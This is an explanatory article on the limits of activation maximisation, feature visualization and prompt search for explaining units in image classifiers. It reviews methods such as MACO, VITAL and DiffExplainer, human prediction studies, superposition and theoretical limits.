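# The limits of prompt search and proxy objectives for explaining neural network features

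## What it means to explain a unit by searching for its inputs

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose how the network learns, but training sets its millions or billions of weights, and nobody specifies what any part of the network is for. Interpretability is the attempt to work this out after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

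One of the older techniques for explaining part of a neural network is to find the inputs that activate it most strongly and infer from them what it detects. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe this technique in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. It has a parallel in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a certain angle. Neuroscientists call the images that a cell responds to strongly its preferred stimuli.

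A unit is any quantity inside a neural network that a researcher wants to explain, such as a single neuron, a channel (in an image network, one detector repeated at every position in the picture), or a direction (a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer). For each input $x$, the unit has a numerical activation $s(x)$. Explaining the unit means saying which properties of $x$ make $s(x)$ large.

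### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned the search into an optimisation problem and named it activation maximisation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} s(x)$$

The solution $x^*$ is the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed overall size $\rho$. Without the size limit, even the simplest unit has no best input. A first-layer unit computes $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so scaling up any input with $w \cdot x > 0$ raises the activation. With the size fixed, the best input is $\rho w / \|w\|$, a picture of the unit's weights.

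Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from random pixels and computed the gradient, a list of how much $s(x)$ would change with a small change to each pixel. They moved the image a step in the gradient's direction, rescaled it to the average size of the dataset's examples, and repeated these steps until the activation had almost stopped rising. They kept the network's weights fixed throughout.

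Erhan and colleagues ran this search on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images, using nine random starting points for each unit. Most starts for a unit led to roughly the same pattern. They found this very surprising, and took it to mean that a unit's response has one dominant peak, so the input at that peak describes the unit well. That inference is weaker than it looks, because different random starts often converge on similar images even for units that respond to several distinct kinds of input, as Nguyen and colleagues point out.

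### Unit, search space and objective

Every method of this kind requires choosing a unit, a set of candidate inputs and a score. Suppose a researcher sets out to explain a unit in an image classifier, not yet knowing that it fires almost only for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The researcher must first choose the unit to explain. A single neuron is the obvious choice, but a direction that combines it with neighbouring neurons might respond only to cats, which would be simpler to explain.

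The search space is the set of inputs that the search can try. If it is a collection of pet photographs, the search won't find a car. If it is every possible grid of pixels, it includes every image of a cat or a car, along with a vastly larger number of images that show nothing recognizable. If it consists of prompts for an image generator, the search can only find images that the generator produces from text.

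The objective is the score that the search tries to raise. The simplest choice is $s(x)$, but even for a classifier's output units, one per class, this score can be defined in more than one way. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, compares a class's raw score with its probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other classes. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the other classes' scores, and maximising the raw score gave better-looking pictures. But Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably also activate the unit for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, so the picture may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit.

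Researchers often optimise a proxy, either alongside the unit's activation or in place of it, because the proxy is easier to optimise or gives more readable results. Suppose the researcher studying the cat-and-car unit maximises the classifier's "cat" score instead of the unit's activation. The search will return clear examples of cats, all of which activate the unit, but it will never return the cars that also activate it.

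### Three ways to search

The most direct method is to run a fixed dataset through the network and keep the examples that activate the unit most. The images are real, and the researcher can also inspect those that activate the unit only moderately. But real images contain many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that if an image of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the image alone does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. They also warn that the usual nine top images may show only one of several things a unit responds to. If a unit responded to both car fronts and cat faces, but slightly more to car fronts, all nine could be cars.

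Optimising an input from scratch helps separate features that often appear together in images, such as a bird and the branch it sits on. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that such an image establishes a causal link, because everything in it is there to make the neuron fire more. Researchers call this practice feature visualization when they present the result as an explanation of the unit. Its weakness is that the search readily produces images that don't occur in the world.

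A third method uses a generator, a model that produces images from more compact inputs. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the search varies a code of 4,096 numbers, which the generator turns into a picture. The classifier under study takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers, so the search space is far smaller than if the search varied the pixels directly. Nearly every code also produces a picture that resembles a photograph. The drawback, according to *Feature Visualization*, is that it may be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the generator. If the imaginary unit responds only to headlights and a grille, a generator that has learned from photographs will probably add the rest of the car.

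### Why an unconstrained search finds noise

Nguyen and colleagues started with a random image and optimised it, without any other constraint, to raise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard image classifier. CaffeNet classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looked like fine-grained noise.

The noise forms partly because many tiny pixel changes add up. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the activation rises by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$. If every pixel value moves by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the activation, the total rise is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. With 150,000 terms in the sum, the activation can rise a lot while no single pixel changes much and no recognisable object forms. The same effect makes it possible to alter a photograph of a school bus almost invisibly so that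 a network labels it an ostrich. *Feature Visualization* also attributes some of the noise to layers that skip over pixels or pool them into blocks, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. According to the article, nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,s(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

Here $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Total variation, a common choice for $R$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle but also sharp edges, which many units detect. Other researchers blur the image slightly at each step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns that survive the movement can build up. A more ambitious option is a natural-image prior, a model of how probable each image is. The penalty then becomes $-\log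 p(x)$, which is larger for less probable images.

A penalty is a proxy objective, and it can change the answer. Give the cat-and-car unit some invented numbers:

| Candidate | $s(x)$ | $R(x)$ | Score at $\lambda=0$ | Score at $\lambda=0.5$ | Score at $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern | 20 | 30 | 20 | 5 | −40 |
| Car front | 9 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Cat face | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |

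For the same unit, the search returns noise when there is no penalty, a car when the penalty is mild, and a cat when it is strong.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a conflict between two demands. An explanation should be faithful, which they take to mean that its images strongly activate the unit, and interpretable, which they measure by how close its images are to natural images. Pushing for stronger activation leads towards noise, while pushing for naturalness leads to generic pictures that have little to do with the unit. In a fuller sense, faithfulness is how well an explanation matches whatever drives the unit, so strong activation is necessary but not enough. A gallery of cat faces, for example, strongly activates the imaginary unit but leaves out half of what drives it.

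### Steering with words

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains, usually guided by a text prompt. A researcher can therefore search over prompts by trying one, generating images from it, measuring the unit's activation on them, and revising the prompt. The best prompt found may also serve as a description of the unit.

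The search method depends on what counts as a prompt. A language model or text encoder first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that it learned in training. A hard prompt consists of actual tokens. A person can read it, but gradient ascent needs intermediate points to step to, and there are none between tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. A soft prompt consists of embedding vectors, which the search adjusts directly. Gradient ascent works well on these, but the vectors it finds need not correspond to any words, so the prompt may explain nothing even when the images activate the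 unit.

Many prompt searches also rely on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each outputs a vector of the same length. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions, computes all $N \times N$ similarities, and adjusts the encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the mismatched pairs score low. *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025), a paper on recovering prompts from images, writes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, times a scaling factor $c$:

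$$\mathrm{Sim}(I,T) = c\,\frac{f_{\mathrm{img}} \cdot f_{\mathrm{txt}}}{\|f_{\mathrm{img}}\|\,\|f_{\mathrm{txt}}\|}$$

This formula does not include the unit's activation, so a search that uses CLIP can find words that fit a set of pictures very well and still miss the detail in those pictures that the unit detects.

### Units with several meanings

The cat-and-car unit is based on a real neuron, 4e:55 in Google's image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because the optimised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. The images come from *Feature Visualization*, which optimised several at once and added a term that favoured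 differences between them. That term can also introduce details that have nothing to do with the unit.

Responding to varied inputs does not by itself make a unit polysemantic. Another neuron in the same network responds to many kinds of ball, which look quite different but belong to one concept. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the network's behaviour for both concepts, which is a stricter test than high activation.

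The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active often, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it kept more of them and let their directions overlap. With five directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature at full strength also produces a signal of $\cos 72^\circ$, or about 0.31, along each neighbouring direction. If features seldom occur together, the network can filter out these false signals. Each of the two neurons takes part in representing several features, so neither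 has a single meaning.

Toy networks can exhibit superposition, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

If features are directions that overlap, a method is needed to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder $E$ turns $h$ into a longer list $z$, most of whose values are zero, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training minimises

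$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \alpha\|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstructed activations, and the second penalizes the total size of the entries in $z$, which drives most of them to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is an SAE feature, usually with a narrower meaning than a neuron. Ideally, an SAE on the imaginary unit's layer would have one feature for cat faces and another for car fronts. The researcher could then search for the inputs of each feature separately, using a single entry of $z$ as $s(x)$.

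In practice, SAE features can duplicate one another, and a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, so the general feature doesn't fire where it should. Neurons can still be useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one type of language-model layer form as sparse a basis for features as SAEs do.

### Features that words do not capture

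A unit can have a single, consistent meaning that a short description in words does not capture. Such a feature is non-verbal. Barez and colleagues allow for such features by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that need not have a natural human description. They add that research has mostly studied concepts people can readily understand.

How easily a unit's feature can be put into words is a matter of degree. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of InceptionV1 units that turned out to detect fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. One sentence now describes these units, but few people would have thought to write it before studying them. The word "curve" fits all the curve detectors in the same network, but each responds to curves at one orientation, with a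 radius of around 60 pixels, and no everyday word distinguishes it from the others. A search over pixels can draw the right curve for such a unit, but a search over short prompts can do so only if some phrase happens to make the generator draw that curve, and even then the phrase may describe the curve poorly.

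## Optimised images: tests of whether they explain a unit

In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described a method for optimising images that gave unusually clear pictures of what units in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to. Later researchers extended the method to larger networks and made the pictures even clearer. But in most tests of whether the pictures help a person predict what a unit will do, ordinary photographs helped at least as much.

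### From noise to a picture

The search starts from random noise and runs for 2,560 steps. At each step, the software shifts the image at random by up to 16 pixels, enlarges or shrinks it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It measures the unit's activation on this altered copy, then uses the gradient to change the original. These random changes suppress noise, but using them assumes that whatever the unit detects survives them. That assumption is safer for a unit that detects eyes or wheels than for one that is sensitive to small differences in angle.

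The recipe also uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and make up the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and make up the fine detail. Blurring the image at every step amounts to penalising waves more the higher their frequency, so it suppresses all fine detail, including sharp edges, as if it were noise.

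The 2017 recipe avoids this by rescaling the waves so that every frequency carries equal energy, then adjusting the waves instead of the pixels. The rescaling assumes that neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere in an image. It changes the path of the search, and so which of many local peaks the search reaches, but not which image has the highest score. Even very long runs kept improving slowly, so the finished picture also depends on when the researcher stops.

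A clear optimised image can still suggest the wrong explanation of a unit. For one InceptionV1 unit, the basic search produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

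### MACO: fixing the mix of frequencies

The 2017 recipe works poorly on more recent networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to make images for all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. On average, these images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train and test most image classifiers. Adding more random shifts and rotations did not solve the problem.

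Their method, MACO, removes the freedom that produces the noise. Each wave in an image has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{photos}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

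Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with a little added noise. Fel and colleagues searched the phases because people recognise objects mainly from phase. The method has no penalty weight $\lambda$ to tune, since no image in the search space can have an unnatural amount of fine detail.

MACO relies on the assumption that the average mix of frequencies in natural images suits every unit. An image of perfectly even stripes has nearly all its energy at a single frequency, so MACO can't produce one, even for a unit that responds only to such stripes. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative picture may sometimes need to depart from that mix.

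Within that limit, the images improved. Fel and colleagues made class images for a ResNet, a widely used type of deep classifier, and showed them to six other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, they gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the MACO images, compared with 20% to 64% of images from the 2017 recipe. The improvement came with weaker activation. On another network, removing the random crop and the noise more than doubled the target class's average score, from about 5 to 11.7, but made the images less like photographs of that class. Zhou and colleagues found that MACO's images for features of the newer model DINOv3 often still contained high-frequency artefacts.

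### VITAL: matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations in the network's earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For an output unit, the reference images are random photographs of the class, and for a unit inside the network, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

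To compare two spreads, the method takes one channel's activations at all $n$ positions in the image and sorts them from lowest to highest. It does the same for each reference image, averages the sorted lists, and minimises the mean squared difference:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - \bar z^{\,\text{ref}}_{(i)}\big)^2$$

If a channel detects eyes, ordinary activation maximisation tends to cover the picture with eyes, because each one raises the score. Photographs of dogs activate the channel strongly in only a couple of places, so a picture full of eyes would have far too many high values in its sorted list to match theirs. For inner units, Görgün and colleagues also multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit. Otherwise, the picture for a unit that detects animals' ears could include grass because animals often stand on it.

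VITAL's class images are much easier to recognise. ResNet50 correctly classified 99.9% of the VITAL images made for it, compared with 29.4% for MACO. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, correctly identified 66.6% of them, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' free descriptions of VITAL's class images were also closer to the true class names than their descriptions of images from the other methods.

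These results don't settle whether VITAL explains inner units better. Participants rated its pictures of inner units by how well they matched the patches that most activated the unit, and VITAL builds its pictures to resemble such patches. The method also depends on the reference images covering what the unit responds to. If all the top patches for the cat-and-car unit showed cars, VITAL would draw a car, and nothing in its objective would steer it towards cats.

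### Can people predict what a unit will do?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the 2017 recipe by asking people to predict activations. Participants saw reference images, either optimised images or photographs, that activated an InceptionV1 unit very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experimenters made the task as easy as they could by drawing the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range.

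The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people. People also did better with photographs on units that earlier researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain the result.

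Defenders of optimised images can reasonably reply to this experiment that a photograph may help people match one picture to another without showing them which part of it the unit responds to. A unit that detects only dogs' eyes and a unit that detects whole dogs' faces could respond most strongly to the same photographs, but their optimised images should differ. *Feature Visualization* gives this as the main reason for optimising images instead of looking through a dataset.

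A year later, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that a unit detected eyes would choose the copy with the eyes visible.

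The study tested 323 crowd workers, and two of its authors took the test as experts. The references differed between groups of workers. One group saw a mixture of optimised images and photographs, and another saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The table compares the results with those of the earlier experiment.

| Reference images | Two different photographs | Two occluded copies, crowd workers | Two occluded copies, experts |
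|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82% | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 92% | 67% | 73% |
| Both | not tested | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred photographs | not tested | 66% | 70% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% | 62% |

On the task where optimised images should have had the clearest advantage, they helped only a little, and no more than photographs did. For comparison, a simple rule that ignores the unit and picks the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right 63% of the time. The test is coarse, because a square of fixed size can't cover an eye without covering other parts of the face, so it might miss a finer kind of understanding that optimised images provide.

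Some of the weakness may be specific to the 2017 recipe. Fel and colleagues ran a similar occlusion test with 174 people, using output units from three classifiers. People who saw MACO images did better than people who saw images from the older recipe. The results of this second group did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no images. The study did not test whether MACO images help more than photographs, the simplest alternative.

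### Larger models and harder questions

Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and less need to pack several features into each. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in 2023 with the two-photograph task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units in nine models. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) and 89 million, and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images.

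Model size made little difference to people's scores. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all the models, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs on every model. They helped more on a ResNet trained to resist adversarial noise than on an ordinary ResNet, which suggests that noise is part of the reason they help less than photographs. Photographs were still far more helpful on the noise-resistant network.

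The most worrying result for both methods was that accuracy fell when people had to choose between slightly less extreme photographs. Earlier tests had used photographs from the very top and bottom of a unit's activation range. With photographs at the 99th percentile, for example, accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and close to chance when they were optimised images. People had learned to recognise the inputs that activate a unit most, which told them little about inputs that activate it strongly but not maximally.

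In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task itself. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for units in a ResNet and 53.6% for units in a vision transformer. Participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out an answer. If those references showed corn, for instance, they could reject the new photograph with corn in it.

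This changes comparisons between models. The ResNet originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was further above its own baseline. The comparison between optimised images and photographs is less affected. In one condition of the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not use this kind of elimination. Scores were still higher with photographs (73%) than with optimised images (65%).

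Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. They showed people a MACO image of an SAE feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it and heatmaps of where it is active in each. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis included 377 people and features from six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median clicking score was 86 for a classifier trained on labelled images and between 71 and about 80 for four general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv3.

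The scores for SAE features are encouraging, but every participant saw the optimised image together with the photographs and heatmaps, so we cannot tell from them what the optimised image contributed. The study also gives a reason to distrust how clear an explanation feels. People were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

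### Does the network process them like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images show almost anything, while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. Few networks have been altered this way, so they also devised a check that applies to ordinary ones.

The check uses the output units of an unmodified InceptionV1 because their function is known. If an optimised "cat" image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured the correlation between the two activation patterns at each layer and scaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

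The similarity was close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, the activations from photographs of cats were about as similar to those from the optimised cat as to those from photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. Differences in the earliest layers would matter little, since an optimised image may have unusual colours or textures. But the mismatch continued into layers that earlier work had described as detecting parts of objects, where the optimised cat and photographs of cats ought to produce somewhat similar activations.

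The optimised images may still represent the output unit correctly. They activate it, and a picture that isolates a few causes should differ somewhat from photographs full of incidental detail. But the result undermines the stronger claim that such images show how the network processes natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside examples from the dataset.

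### What a maximum can guarantee

Better optimisation cannot fully solve the problem, because we can infer little about the rest of a function from its highest point. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this observation as a theorem. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with $d$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They suppose the search works perfectly and gives the user four things, written $\Phi(f)$: the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activations. The user may then apply any rule $D$ to predict the unit's activation on other images.

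One rule is to ignore the pictures and always guess halfway between the two activations. That guess is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule $D$ and every unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ of the same general type with exactly the same highest and lowest images and activations, for which

$$\sup_x \big|\,f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\,\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

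Two units could both reach their maximum of 1 on the same picture of a car and their minimum of 0 on the same blank picture. One might also reach 0.99 on cats, while the other stays near 0. Their optimised images are identical, so any prediction about cats based only on those images would be the same for both units and badly wrong for at least one.

The result holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the standard way to reduce their errors, and for functions that only rise as each pixel value rises. For all of these, a user can't even be sure from the pictures whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The user can be sure of this if they also know a low enough limit on how quickly the activation can change as the image changes. Among the function types that Geirhos and colleagues list, exact prediction is possible only for constant functions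 and straight-line functions of a single input value.

Even a simple weighted sum of pixels fails the test. With two pixels, the functions $f_1 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $f_2 = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ each have a maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1 and a minimum of 0 when both are 0. On the image $(1, 0)$, however, $f_1$ gives 0.9 and $f_2$ gives 0.1. This failure depends on letting each pixel range freely between 0 and 1. If the search instead fixes the overall size of the input, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the best input is a scaled copy of the weights, and a user who knows the highest and lowest values can recover the whole function.

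The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that optimised images are useless for the units that training produces. Participants in the prediction experiments did learn something from them. The theorem also applies to any explanation that consists only of a unit's extremes, including the single photograph that activates it most. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as activations across the middle of a unit's range, before they can trust a description based on its peak.

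### The most probable image is not a typical one

A separate argument is about the kind of image a search for a maximum returns, even when a good model of natural images keeps it realistic. The simplest high-dimensional example is a Gaussian distribution, in which each image is plain grey with an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, added to each of its $d$ pixel values. The probability density of an image at distance $r$ from plain grey is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so the most probable single image, or mode, is plain grey.

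The most probable image is blank, but a random draw almost always looks like television static. The squared distance from the centre, $r^2$, is a sum of $d$ random terms that each average 1, so it is close to $d$, and $r$ is close to $\sqrt d$. For an image with 154,587 pixel values, $\sqrt d$ is about 393, and nearly every draw lies within 3 units of that distance. The density at any one point that far out is much lower than at the centre, but the volume of a thin shell grows in proportion to $r^{d-1}$, which more than makes up for the lower density.

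*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) uses the same grey image to introduce the typical set, the region whose points are about as probable as an average draw. An input can therefore have a very high probability density and still be unlike anything the distribution normally produces, as *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on spotting unusual inputs, points out.

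Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found the same effect in models of real images. They steered diffusion models towards images with a higher model-assigned probability than the usual output. The results were blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which steering began. The training data contained no cartoons, and normal sampling never produced such images. On a set of face photographs, the models' probability estimates closely tracked how little information an image contained, so plainer pictures scored higher.

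Activation maximisation with a penalty has the same tendency. Zhou and colleagues show that the image that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the mode of a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x)-\lambda R(x)}$, in which $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ acts as a crude model of natural images. A total-variation penalty, for example, amounts to assuming that smooth images are the most common, so the resulting image reflects both that assumption and whatever the unit detects. Even with a better image model, a search for the single best image would still return a mode. Zhou and colleagues argue that this mode may be a "super-stimulus", an image with extreme activation that does not represent the natural images to which the unit responds.

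In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a network that predicts activity in the human visual system. The predicted response to their images for a face-selective region was about four times the response to an ordinary photograph of a face. Across successive visual areas, the images grew larger in scale and more complex, in the order that neuroscientists already knew. The images therefore reflected real properties of these areas even though they were unlike normal inputs.

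Defenders can therefore accept the argument about typical images without giving up the method. An image that contains only what a unit needs will be atypical, because real scenes contain much else, and leaving out the rest separates an eye from the face around it. Researchers also continue to find new uses for the technique. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), for example, applies it to SAE features inside diffusion models. But the defence can't justify using one optimised image to summarise everything that activates a unit.

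The strongest support for using optimised images as evidence of what causes a response comes from a study of the human brain. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used a network-based model of brain responses to optimise images to drive chosen regions of the human visual system. They then showed the images to people in a brain scanner and confirmed that the method worked on real brains, even though the gradients used to optimise the images had passed only through the model.

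## DiffExplainer and DEXTER: searching over prompts for an image generator

An image generator can replace the penalties that keep optimised images from turning into noise. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) searches over prompts for a diffusion model, so nearly every candidate image looks like a picture of something. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), from a largely overlapping team, restricts the search to real words and uses a language model to describe what the resulting images have in common. Both systems have revealed surprising things about what drives a classifier's named outputs, but there is much less evidence that they can explain units inside a network.

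### How DiffExplainer searches

DiffExplainer links several trained networks and keeps all their weights fixed. CLIP's text encoder turns a prompt into vectors, which guide a diffusion model as it removes noise from a compressed image. A decoder expands the result into pixels, and the classifier under study processes the finished picture. Let $G(z,c)$ be the image that the generator makes from random noise $z$ and prompt $c$. To explain a hidden unit with activation $s$, the search looks for

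$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,s(G(z,c))\,\big]$$

This is the prompt whose images have the highest average activation across all the noise the generator might start from. For a class output $k$, the search instead minimises the cross-entropy, where $p_k(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$ for image $x$:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p_k(G(z,c))\,\big]$$

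Neither formula contains a penalty $R(x)$, because the generator already keeps the images realistic.

The search uses a soft prompt, so it can follow a gradient. The gradient passes from the classifier back through the picture, the denoising steps and the text encoder to the prompt. An ordinary diffusion model can take hundreds of denoising steps, which would make the search very slow. Pennisi and colleagues therefore used a faster variant that needs fewer than ten.

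They also draw new noise at every step of the search. With the same noise throughout, the search would find a prompt that works only for that noise. New noise avoids this because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_c\,\mathbb{E}_z[s(G(z,c))] = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_c\, s(G(z,c))]$$

The gradient from a single random image is therefore correct on average, even though any one step may go astray.

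In its simplest form, the prompt is one adjustable embedding between the start-of-text and end-of-text markers. A researcher can also put ordinary words before the embedding, such as "a texture of" to search for textures that raise the score of a class.

The search returns a prompt, which can produce any number of images. Averaging the unit's activation over those images partly answers the objection that a single best image is atypical. A prompt that gives an activation of 20 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest averages 2, so it loses to a prompt that reliably gives 5. But averaging does not help with polysemantic units. If the cat-and-car unit's average activation is 9 on pictures of cars and 8 on pictures of cats, a prompt that produces each half the time averages 8.5, so the search will prefer a prompt that produces only cars.

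### The padlock class

The clearest example in the DiffExplainer paper uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist adversarial noise. The search targets "padlock", one of this classifier's 1,000 outputs. At each step, the generator makes a picture from the current prompt, the classifier computes the probability that it shows a padlock, and the gradient adjusts the prompt to raise that probability. The final prompt produces pictures of a wood pattern with no padlock.

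The classifier has apparently learned to treat wood as a sign of a padlock, perhaps because many padlocks in its training photographs hang on wooden doors. Researchers call such a cue spurious because it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. The pictures show that wood alone can raise the padlock output, but not that the classifier needs wood or ignores the padlock itself. A researcher would have to test those possibilities with photographs of padlocks on metal gates and of bare planks.

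Because the output is named "padlock", anyone can see that pictures containing only wood are missing something. If the same pictures came from an unnamed hidden unit, the obvious conclusion would be that the unit detects wood, and the pictures would not show whether the search had missed something else.

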